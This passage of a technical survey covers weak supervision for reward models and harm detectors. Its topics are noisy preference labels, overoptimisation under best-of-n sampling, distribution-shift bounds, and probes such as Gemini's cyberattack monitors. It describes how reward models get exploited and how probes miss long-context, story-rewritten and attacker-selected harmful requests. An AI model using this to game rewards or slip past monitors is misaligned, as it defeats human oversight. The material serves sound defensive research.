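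*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) found that preferred answers were longer on average in all four datasets it studied, two labelled by people and two by GPT-4. A simple rule that favours the longer answer agreed with 52% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 70% in the much smaller MT-Bench. Longer answers may often be better, so these figures don't measure how often the labels are wrong. To separate length from quality, a developer needs trusted comparisons in which the shorter answer is better.

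### How noisy preference data are

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, which flags labels that contradict a trained model's confident predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
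| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two highest figures may overstate the errors. Pan and colleagues train on ratings of single answers. Their 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF are about twice the number of pairs in that dataset, which suggests that they treated each answer separately. The better of two poor answers, labeled "preferred", can then look like a mistake even though the comparison was right. Cleanlab can also undercount errors, because it can't flag those that the trained model has learned, such as a shared preference for longer answers.

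SelectiveRM handles unreliable labels with optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points so that the total difference between matched points is as small as possible. One set contains the answers with their labels, and the other the same answers with the model's predicted ratings. The difference is small when two answers have similar meanings and similar ratings. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction *κ* of the data, which leaves out the answers whose labels conflict most with the ratings of similar answers. The best *κ* is roughly one minus the noise rate, so the developer still needs to estimate that rate.

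To test this, Pan and colleagues flipped training labels in the three datasets with the fewest flags. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean squared error was 0.089 with plain training, 0.062 with the best of 15 rival methods, and 0.057 with SelectiveRM. On UltraFeedback, SelectiveRM's lead over the best rival was only 0.001. They also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 0.745 on the HarmBench safety test with SelectiveRM and 0.727 with plain training. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when errors form a consistent pattern. If most long, poor answers are labeled "good", the wrong labels agree with one another and the filter keeps them.

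Labels that record how strongly someone prefers an answer can also limit the damage from noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) uses seven-point ratings that run from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". It trains the reward model together with cut-offs that divide the gap between two answers' scores into seven ranges, one for each rating. With 25% of the ratings replaced by random ones, the model did as well on a standard benchmark as with clean data, and it still learned something useful at 50%.

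Replacing 25% of the ratings with random ones reverses only about 11% of the preferences, because a random rating points the wrong way three times in seven. Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted up to 100% of the ratings by one step, and the average benchmark score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 on clean data. A one-step shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Neither test resembles a bias toward long answers, which can reverse strong preferences in a predictable way.

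### Pseudolabels for comparisons

When trusted comparisons are scarce, a developer can also use simple rules to label new pairs. Hauptvogel and colleagues combined rules about length, readability, sentiment and vocabulary. When they added the 1,890 most confident rule-based labels to 2,419 comparisons labelled by GPT-4, F1 rose from about 61% to 63.4%. Adding 21,242 labels lowered it to 59.3%. On HH-RLHF, no amount of rule-based labels helped a model that already had 14,472 human ones. Hauptvogel and colleagues used the evaluation results to choose how many labels to add, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably gain less.

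Unlabelled answers often come without a rival. A company may have thousands of expert answers to questions, each on its own. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, turn such answers into training data with a method called SSPO:

1. Train on the labelled pairs, and look at the scores of the preferred and rejected answers.
2. Estimate the threshold that separates the two groups with the fewest mistakes.
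3. Treat each unpaired answer above the threshold as a winner and each one below it as a loser, as if its rival scored exactly at the threshold.
4. Train on both kinds of data and update the threshold as the scores change. The labelled pairs have all the weight at first, and their weight then falls towards their share of the data.

The schedule in step 4 protects against mistakes early on, when the scores of good and bad answers still overlap heavily. Lee and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, some threshold separates every winner from every loser if the two groups' average scores are far enough apart. For 611 pairs and 95% confidence, the theorem requires the averages to be about nine standard deviations apart. Real preference data are much less clearly separated, so the theorem gives little assurance in practice.

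The experiments are more encouraging. Like DPO, SSPO trains the language model itself, so Lee and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 Turbo rated the trained model's answers above a reference model's, after adjusting for length. With 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 unpaired answers, a Mistral model won 26.7% of comparisons, while the best rival method won 18.2% with the same pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. With Llama 3 and 611 pairs, SSPO only matched the best rival. In one example, the trained model copied the step-by-step format of a similar unpaired answer, so part of the gain may come from imitating good answers rather than from judging quality better.

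One of Lee and colleagues' noise tests is hard to interpret. They trained GPT-2 on a toy task and reversed half of the labels, so the labels carried no information and 1 − 2*η* was zero. SSPO was still right 76% of the time with ten labelled pairs, but only 56% with 100. Its accuracy with ten pairs must have come from something other than the labels, such as a tendency GPT-2 already had.

Using a single threshold for all questions also causes a problem, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores and so doesn't make scores comparable between questions. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one question whose answers score 101 and 100, and another whose answers score 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but with any threshold between 1 and 100, both answers to the first question count as good and both answers to the second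 count as bad.

PerSPL fixes this by adding a small penalty on the square of each pair's average score, which pushes the scores in both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5. It's designed for personalised reward models, which predict what a particular user prefers. For each user, it fits a rising curve that converts an answer's score into the probability that the user would choose that answer. It gives an unpaired answer a pseudolabel only if that probability is high or low enough, for example above 80% or below 20%. It then retrains the model from scratch with the pseudolabels and repeats the process. It fits the curve only to the user's real comparisons, so wrong pseudolabels can affect the curve only through the scores.

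In four tests on users whose comparisons were part of the main training data, adding unlabelled answers lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points without the penalty, but raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty. The penalty alone had almost no effect. On real conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, with 25 labelled pairs per user, PerSPL was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the best rival.

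These label budgets are smaller than training a new reward model would require. Xu and colleagues built PerSPL on the internal representations of Skywork-Reward-V2, which had already learned from millions of comparisons. PerSPL only had to learn from the 25 pairs how one user differs from other people.

### Learning how much each comparison should count

Random-flip corrections treat all comparisons alike, and SelectiveRM relies on the noisy data to identify their own errors. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, instead use a small set of trusted comparisons to decide how much each noisy one should count:

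1. Give every noisy comparison a weight of 1 and train a reward model on the weighted data.
2. Measure the model's loss on the trusted set.
3. Calculate how that loss would have changed if each noisy comparison had carried slightly more weight during training.
4. Lower the weights of comparisons that increase the loss and raise the weights of those that reduce it, with zero as the minimum. Then train again.

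Step 3 is the difficult one because a comparison that changes the model's parameters early in training affects everything the model learns afterwards. Driss and colleagues include these later effects by calculating the gradient through long stretches of training. In their tests, this worked significantly better than calculating it only one training step ahead, as earlier methods often did.

In the main test, the noisy data were 155,577 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users. The trusted set contained 6,796 comparisons of answers about science, mathematics and programming, labeled by qualified people or automatic checks. On another 6,796 comparisons of the same kind, learned weights gave a loss of 0.578. TRAK, the best method for selecting useful examples, gave 0.619, and training on all the data equally gave about 0.68. Guessing gives 0.693, so the model learned almost nothing about technical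 answers from the unweighted user data. Even 0.578 is modest, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 56% every time.

When some of the selection methods kept only a small share of the data, the preferred answers in that share were also unusually long, and the loss rose sharply. Driss and colleagues think the reward models had learned to use length as a shortcut.

Learned weights also made machine labels more useful. Driss and colleagues combined 45,000 human comparisons with 110,000 labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Training on the mixture with equal weights worked no better than training on the human comparisons alone, but with learned weights it worked better than training on either source alone.

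The weights can transfer to larger models and new data. Driss and colleagues learned them with a model of half a billion parameters, and the same weights improved models of up to 7 billion. They also trained a rule that predicts a comparison's weight from its text. A rule learned on about 50,000 comparisons improved training on more than three times as many. One calculation can therefore serve many training runs.

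The "small" trusted set of 6,796 comparisons is still large by the standards of expert review. At the attorneys' rate of $100 a check, it would cost about $680,000. The other trusted set in the study contained 3,000 comparisons. One result suggests that setting the weights takes fewer. When Driss and colleagues used 250 trusted comparisons to set the weights and trained directly on the rest, the model did better than when they trained directly on all of them. This held for every size of trusted set they tried, but the smallest had about 1,700 comparisons.

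A trusted set can reveal that labellers share a preference for longer answers if it contains comparisons in which a short answer beats a long one. Reweighting can then emphasise the noisy comparisons in which labellers chose the shorter answer despite that preference. But weights can't reverse a label, so if the labellers got every comparison of some kind wrong, reweighting can at most remove those comparisons from the data.

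In Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues used more human effort, guiding LLM judges with human-verified pairs. The judges can replace a wrong label instead of just giving it less weight. This process yielded 26 million curated pairs. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on this data beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average across seven benchmarks, and an 8-billion-parameter version ranked first among open models on all seven.

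### Overoptimisation

All the results so far measure reward models on ordinary answers. In practice, a developer might generate 100 answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*n* sampling. An answer can score highly because it's good or because the reward model overrates it, so the chosen answer is usually overrated.

Suppose that true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error of the same size. The best of 100 answers then has an average score of 3.5 but an average quality of only 1.8. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for such errors. The expected quality is the score multiplied by

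Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

which is one half here. Half of the apparent gain is therefore an illusion, but quality still rises as *n* grows.

Quality can fall if a few errors are very large. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a flaw that leads the reward model to score the answer 10, although its true quality is −3. The other answers are as before.

| Answers per question | Chance that the winner is flawed | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
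|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | −1.1 |

The reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers collapses. An ordinary test on 200 random comparisons would probably miss the flaw, because there is a 67% chance that none of the 400 answers has it.

Gao and colleagues measured this effect with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and validate smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised outputs and the original ones, which for best-of-*n* sampling is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

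*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

Here *α* describes the early gains and *β* how quickly errors erode them. The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). If *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the gold score is 0.90 at *n* = 10 and 1.18 at *n* = 100. It peaks at 1.25 near *n* = 1,400 and falls to 1.16 at *n* = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted their results up to 60,000.

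Reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to produce high-scoring outputs, followed a similar curve, with *β* ln *d* in place of *βd*. Penalizing KL divergence, the usual safeguard, worked no better in these experiments than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

More comparisons improved the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but reward models of every size learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the amount of data helped substantially, whereas training on the same data four times didn't. The 2,000 threshold comes from experiments in 2022 on GPT-3 models that had no earlier training on preferences. A developer who starts from an existing reward model, as Xu and colleagues did, may need far fewer comparisons.

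### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Their argument starts from the fact that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. If a share *p* of those are relevant to a given question, the developer has information about at most 2*pM* useful candidates. The expected best of *m* draws from a bell curve grows only as √(2 ln *m*). They prove that the gain in true quality is at most

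*σ*√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of quality and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* reaches the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may start to exploit errors.

If *p* is 1%, 1,000 comparisons support a *K* of about 3.0, equivalent to choosing the best of 56 answers. With 100,000 comparisons, *K* rises to 7.6, equivalent to choosing the best of about 5,400. This hundredfold increase in data raises the largest possible gain by less than 60%, from 2.5*σ* to 3.9*σ*.

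Aouad and colleagues tested the shape of this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97–99% of the variation in performance under both best-of-*n* sampling and another optimisation method. It also held when they added random noise to the labels. The theory assumes that labels depend only on true quality and chance, so it does not cover systematic errors.

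### Finding the errors that optimisation exploits

One remedy is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. In the example above, a flawed answer would then win only if every model overrated it. This works well if the models make different mistakes, but models trained on the same labels are likely to all overrate long answers, and the lowest score will then still favour those answers. Other methods instead lower the scores of answers unlike those in the training data.

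The most direct remedy is to have experts check the answers that optimisation selects. In the example, a random answer has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, but the answer selected from 1,000 has a 63% chance. Checking five such selected answers would reveal the flaw with 99% probability and cost $500. With random answers, the same probability would take about 4,600 checks and cost $460,000. Average quality peaks near *n* = 60 and has barely begun to fall at *n* = 100, where 30 checks on selected answers would reveal the flaw 95% of the time.

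The developer can then turn the experts' verdicts into new comparisons in which the flawed answer loses. After retraining, the developer has to optimise and check again, because the next round will select whatever the new model overrates most. The developer can also use these checks to decide when to stop, by comparing the average quality of winners at different values of *n*. Random checks are still needed to find good answers that the reward model scores too low, because those answers never win.

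## When the data in use differ from the training data

The guarantees in earlier sections assume that a detector receives the same kind of data in use as in training. This is seldom true for long, because users find new ways to phrase requests, companies release new products, and attackers adapt. A detector's recall in use can collapse while its test scores stay high, because the test cases usually come from the same source as the training data.

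### Three kinds of change

Covariate shift occurs when the kinds of inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, a detector trained on short chat messages might start to receive long transcripts from coding agents.

The base rate changes when harmful requests become more or less common but look the same as before. If a company opens a trial chatbot to the public, harmful requests might rise from 0.1% of traffic to 1%. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but the scores no longer work as probabilities. Suppose a detector trained on data that are half harmful gives a request a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of requests in use are harmful, multiplying those odds by 1/99 gives the true chance of harm, about 8%.

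The labeller's error rates can change too. A developer might measure an LLM judge's flip rates on one model's outputs and then use the judge to label another's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well LLM judges could tell whether models' answers to attacks were harmful. The judges' accuracy varied with the model that wrote the answer, the type of attack and the topic, and many judges did little better than guessing in some settings. Correcting the labels with flip rates measured in a different setting would then make them worse.

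A change in the inputs can also change a labeller's average error rate, even if the labeller stays the same. The judge from earlier sections, which catches only 10% of harmful stories, has an overall recall of 90% when stories make up a tenth of harmful requests. If that share rises to half, its recall falls to about 55%.

Unlabelled traffic is often not enough to tell which change has happened. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 5.85% of requests at a 1% base rate. If that share rises to 6.7%, the base rate may have doubled, or the false positive rate may have risen from 5% to 5.9% because harmless users started asking about something new.

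In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) use the term "supervision drift" for a change in the relationship between inputs and weak labels. They studied experiments that used the CRISPR tool Cas13d to alter gene activity. Nobody could measure the true effect directly, so they used a score based on how gene activity changed between day 2 and day 7. On held-out data, the rank correlation between this score and the models' predictions from day-2 data was 0.44. It was 0.40 when they trained on a different type of cell, but 0.01 when they applied the day-2 model to day-7 data.

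Part of this collapse may come from the design. The score is a difference between the two days, so high activity on day 2 tends to lower it and high activity on day 7 tends to raise it. The pattern persisted when Shoeibi and colleagues recomputed the weak labels, but they do not claim that it holds in other fields.

The suggested warning sign, a change in which features best predict the score, could also work for harm detection. In the study, those features were similar across cell types but changed sharply over time. A developer could train one detector on the judge's labels from March and another on its labels from September, then compare which features they rely on. A large difference would be a reason to buy new trusted labels, which could show whether the judge or the traffic had changed.

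### A bound on the error in use

The standard theoretical result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any detector in a given family, such as all linear probes on a model's activations,

error in use ≤ error on the training source + *D* + *λ*.

For any two detectors in the family, the share of cases on which they disagree may differ between the training data and the data from use. The distance *D* is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, *λ*, is the error on the training source plus the error in use of the best single detector for both sources.

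The proof takes three steps. Call the developer's detector *h* and the best joint detector *h*\*.

1. In use, *h* is wrong at most as often as *h*\* is wrong plus how often the two disagree.
2. They disagree in use at most *D* more often than on the training source.
3. On the training source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their errors there.

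The bound is the sum of these terms. If *h* has an error of 3% on the training source, *D* is 10 percentage points and *λ* is 2 points, the error of *h* in use is at most 15%.

Developers can estimate *D* without labels, because checking whether two detectors disagree doesn't require knowing which is right. In practice, they train a classifier to tell training cases from cases in use. If the best classifier has an average error of *e* on the two sources, *D* is roughly 1 − 2*e*. If it can only guess, *D* is zero, and if it is wrong 40% of the time, *D* is 20 points.

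This is an approximation, because the exact calculation requires a classifier that picks out the cases on which two detectors disagree. The formal guarantee also adds a sampling-error term that can be very large. For a linear probe that reads 4,096 activations, reducing that term to five points takes about a billion unlabelled cases from each source.

Unlabelled data cannot reveal *λ*. Suppose a company's policy lets its own security staff ask for help scanning a network for weaknesses but forbids the public to do so. The developer trains a detector on staff requests and uses it on the public's. If both groups send exactly the same requests, *D* is zero. But if 8% of the requests ask for such scans, every detector that reads only the text will get those requests wrong for one group or the other, so *λ* is at least 8 points. Only labels for the public's requests would show this. *A survey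 on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating *λ* usually takes at least some labels for the data in use. A developer could put an upper limit on *λ* by finding one detector that does well on both the training data and the data in use, but would then already have a working detector.

Like earlier bounds on overall error, this one does little to limit errors on rare harmful cases. The same proof applied to harmful cases alone would limit the miss rate, but *D* would then measure the distance between the harmful cases in training and those in use. Estimating that distance would require a sample of harmful cases from use, which the developer can't collect without labels.

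A popular assumption is that each input has the same correct label in training and in use. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that even when this holds, no method can guarantee success without labels from use unless the other two conditions also hold. The inputs must be similar in training and in use, and some detector must do well on both.

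Some methods try to make *D* small by transforming the inputs until the two sources look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues) gives a counterexample in which the transformed data match and the training error is low, but the classifier still fails. For example, if half of each source is harmful, a transformation could match the harmful half of each source with the harmless half of the other. The two sources would then look identical, but a detector that made no errors in training would misclassify every input in use.

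### What reweighting costs

Reweighting corrects for a change in the inputs by making some training examples count for more. Each example gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = share of inputs like *x* in use / share of inputs like *x* in training.

If stories are ten times as common in use as in training, each training story gets a weight of 10 in the loss. As long as the correct labels haven't changed, the expected weighted loss on training data equals the expected unweighted loss in use. The classifier that separates training cases from cases in use can supply the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a 90% chance of coming from use, that input's weight is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

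The cost is that a few examples can dominate the result. Suppose 10 of 200 trusted labels are on stories and have a weight of 20, while the other 190 have a weight of 1. The number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision is roughly

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 390² / (10 × 20² + 190 × 1²) ≈ 36.

These weights would suit traffic in which about half the requests are stories. At the attorneys' rate of $100 a check, the 200 old labels cost $20,000. Labeling 36 requests drawn at random from current traffic would be about as informative and cost $3,600. About 18 of the new labels would be on stories, compared with ten of the old ones.

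Reweighting also can't create missing examples. If the training data contain no stories, there are none to weight more heavily. Even when every kind of input is present, reweighting can make results worse. Ben David and colleagues describe pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly harms it in the other.

With a few trusted labels for data from use, a developer can instead train on both sources, giving a weight of *α* to the error on new labels and 1 − *α* to the error on old ones. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, this weighted error differs from the true error in use by at most (1 − *α*)(*D* + *λ*). If *D* + *λ* is 12 points, setting *α* to one half limits the difference to 6 points. Raising *α* lowers this limit but makes the result depend more on the few new labels. In their experiments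 on product reviews, intermediate values of *α* worked better than using either source alone or weighting every example equally.

### Weak-to-strong training on unfamiliar data

Weak-to-strong training has an extra problem under distribution shift, because the teacher may have to label kinds of data it wasn't trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025). Their teacher was AlexNet, the image classifier from the 2023 experiments, which had learned from clean photographs. It labelled photographs that had 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, fog and noise, and a stronger vision model trained on those labels.

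The student did worse than its teacher in 11 of the 19 cases, whereas with clean photographs it had recovered 74% of the performance gap. The count of 11 is based on results averaged over two versions of the experiment, one with a ready-made AlexNet and one with AlexNet models whose final layer Jeon and colleagues had retrained. The student did worse in six cases in the first version and 14 in the second. Many of the losses were small, but in all 11 cases the teacher was right on less than a quarter of the images, so most of the student's training labels were wrong.

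Reward models have a similar weakness. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that weak-to-strong reward models often came close to models trained on true labels when tested on the kind of comparisons they were trained on, but were fragile on other kinds. It proposes limiting how far training can move the strong model's internal representations from their original state. This limit gave the most balanced results across familiar and unfamiliar data.

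Jeon and colleagues' own remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each one:

1. Train several weak models, usually three, that differ only in their random starting points.
2. Train the student first on cases where all the teachers agree, giving each teacher equal weight.
3. Move to the full data, where each training label is a weighted average of the teachers' predictions.
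4. After each batch, adjust the student to fit the labels better, and adjust the weights to favour the teachers whose predictions best match the student's. The weights always add up to 1.

The table shows how well this worked when the teachers had trained on different data from the student. The image tasks used photos from wildlife cameras in new locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from different years. In the medical task, the teachers had trained on Indian exam questions and labelled American ones. For the last row, they had trained on which answers people found more helpful, then labelled which were more harmless. That row shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, and the other rows show accuracy.

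| Task | Teacher | Student, one teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, RAVEN | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three image tasks, average | 45.6% | 46.8% | 49.7% | 52.0% | 84.1% |
| Product reviews (Llama) | 68.2% | 68.6% | 68.5% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Medical exams (largest student) | 25.7% | 27.6% | 26.1% | 27.7% | 36.4% |
| Harmless answers | 59.8% | 61.4% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

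On images, RAVEN recovered about 16% of the gap, compared with 10% for equal weights. This is the 55% relative improvement that Jeon and colleagues report. The results for reviews and harmless answers are much more encouraging.

RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher without seeing any true labels. Jeon and colleagues explain this by assuming that the teachers' combined predictions resemble the best teacher's. The student first learns from these combined predictions, so the best teacher agrees with the student most and gains weight.

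If most of the teachers make the same mistake, this process favours those teachers. Suppose two teachers each miss 90% of harmful stories and a third catches 90%, and their errors are otherwise independent. All three agree on only 9% of harmful stories, and in nine out of ten of those cases they wrongly label the story harmless. The student therefore first learns that stories are harmless. The third teacher then disagrees with the student more than the others do, so the process gives it less weight.

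This is worse when harm is rare, because the weights depend on agreement over all cases and almost all cases are harmless. RAVEN also gives each teacher the same weight on every input, so it can't weight one teacher more heavily for stories and another for everything else. A version with separate weights for each case did worse, perhaps because it had many more weights to learn.

In the experiments, RAVEN tended to choose the wrong teacher when the teachers differed most in accuracy, which is when the choice matters most. A few trusted labels from the new data could help. Training on the single best teacher, which Jeon and colleagues identified using true labels, gave 51.7% on the image tasks, almost the same as RAVEN's 52.0%. A developer with enough trusted labels to find the best teacher may therefore not need learned weights. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' trust functions can be used to assess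 a teacher case by case, but they require many labelled examples from a related task.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a large difference between training data and data in use for a real product. They trained probes on mostly short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which ordinary code surrounded the harmful request.

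The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose each of 200 harmful tokens scores +5 and every other token scores −1. The probe flags a prompt with 200 other tokens, where the average is +2, but misses one with 900,000 other tokens, where the average is almost exactly −1.

Using only the highest-scoring token solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

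Kramár and colleagues chose a design between these two. It takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens, and uses the highest of those averages. A short harmful passage can then stand out, but a single odd token has less effect. The table compares this design with other detectors. The "rewritten attacks" are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into stories.

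| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Attention probe (learned weights for tokens) | 10% | 88% | 0.0% | 43% |
| Same attention probe, using only the highest-scoring tokens | 8% | 0% | 44% | 4% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 1.2% | 36% |
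| Chosen design, without long training prompts | 9% | 3% | 1.2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 21% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The new design gave a similar result without that cost because the developers knew how the data would change and could design the probe accordingly. The design did not help nearly as much with stories, where the chosen probe's miss rate was almost five times its rate on ordinary short attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data.

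They also pass uncertain cases to a language model, which is usually better at handling unfamiliar inputs. The probe clears requests with scores below one threshold and flags those above a higher one, and the language model decides the rest. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than the probe or the language model alone. Another setting had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for better accuracy.

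This arrangement depends on the probe being uncertain when it is wrong. If a new kind of harmful request gets a very low score, it does not reach the language model. This would happen with long attacks if the probe averages all tokens. A developer can check for such misses by sending the language model a random sample of the requests that the probe has cleared.

Probes can also go out of date even when the traffic stays the same, because updating the model they monitor can change its activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that earlier research had not systematically tested whether probes remain reliable after routine updates.

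### Tests on unseen datasets

Researchers often combine several public datasets, set aside a random part for testing and report nearly perfect results. *False Sense of Security* (2025) warned that such tests overstate how well probes detect malicious prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured by how much, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. He trained a probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for each dataset.

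A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 with ordinary random splits, but 0.912 on unseen datasets. This means the chance that a random harmless prompt scores higher than a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Part of the drop may come from combining the scores of different probes, whose scales can differ, but a developer who sets a fixed threshold in advance would have the same problem.

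The results for individual datasets varied widely. A probe trained partly on emails from the energy company Enron correctly passed 99% of other Enron emails. When trained without any Enron emails, it wrongly flagged 17% of them. The Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in one unseen dataset, but a probe on a smaller Qwen model caught none of them.

One likely reason is that many of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A probe can do well on these by recognising the dataset, for example by learning that anything formatted like an Enron email is harmless. Fomin found that a simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. If a classifier could separate training data from data in use that well, *D* would be about 78 points, and the bound on the error in use would be useless in practice.

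Removing the signals that identified datasets lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, which suggests that some of them also help identify attacks. None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried, including reweighting, raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

Some detectors do generalise well. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. When trained on three of four families of attacks, it still caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the omitted family, with no false positives. Detecting these attempts is a much narrower task than recognising every kind of malicious prompt. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so the test doesn't measure how the detector handles harmless prompts from other sources.

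### Better prompts and broader data

One response to these failures is to change how the probe reads the model. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, follow the user's message with a short instruction to classify it. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction, and the system then removes the instruction so that it doesn't affect the answer. On unseen datasets, this method raised the average AUC by up to about four points and helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset.

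Instructing the model to sort messages into classes called "A" and "B", without explaining what they meant, improved the ranking about as much as instructing it to sort them into "malicious" and "benign". The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest. On one difficult dataset, the Llama probe's AUC rose from 81 to 91 points, but a Qwen model that already did well improved little. David and Fomin do not claim to have closed the gap that Fomin found.

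Changing the prompt of an LLM judge can have a larger effect, though not always a useful one. In Fomin's study, changing the wording raised a judge's recall on one class of attacks from 11% to 93%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 1.4% to 19%, so much of the apparent improvement came from flagging more inputs overall.

The other response is to train on broader data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) compared probes for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction following on 14 test sets. The amount of training data a probe needed depended on how many kinds of case it had to cover, not on how hard each kind was. More examples of the same kinds would therefore do little to improve a detector's performance on stories if its training data included none. Consistent with this, Reflection AI's probe improved on real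 conversations when its training data included some.

Training on data from the new source can restore performance almost completely. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) trained a detector on synthetic examples of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. The detector was 97.6% accurate on synthetic attacks built from unseen templates. On a public dataset written by people, it caught fewer than half of the attacks, as did an existing detector from ProtectAI. A detector from deepset, trained on other examples from that dataset, caught 98.3% of the attacks.

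The last result comes from data similar to the training data, so it doesn't show that the deepset detector generalises. When Fomin tested a deepset detector on his own collection, it caught 99.8% of the attacks but also flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. Training on a new source can solve this problem for that source but not for the next one.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The bounds in this section concern average error over random cases from a fixed source. An attacker chooses cases deliberately and can try many versions of a request, keep the ones that work and share them with others.

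The weights used for reweighting show how much this matters. If no kind of input is more than *W* times as common in use as in training, and the correct labels stay the same, then

error in use ≤ *W* × error on the training source.

The same holds for the miss rate if *W* compares only harmful cases. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of harmful requests in testing. If no harmful request becomes more than 20 times as common in use, the detector will miss at most 2%. But an attacker who finds the requests it misses can send only those. They are then 1,000 times as common among the attacker's requests as in the test, and the bound rises to 100%.

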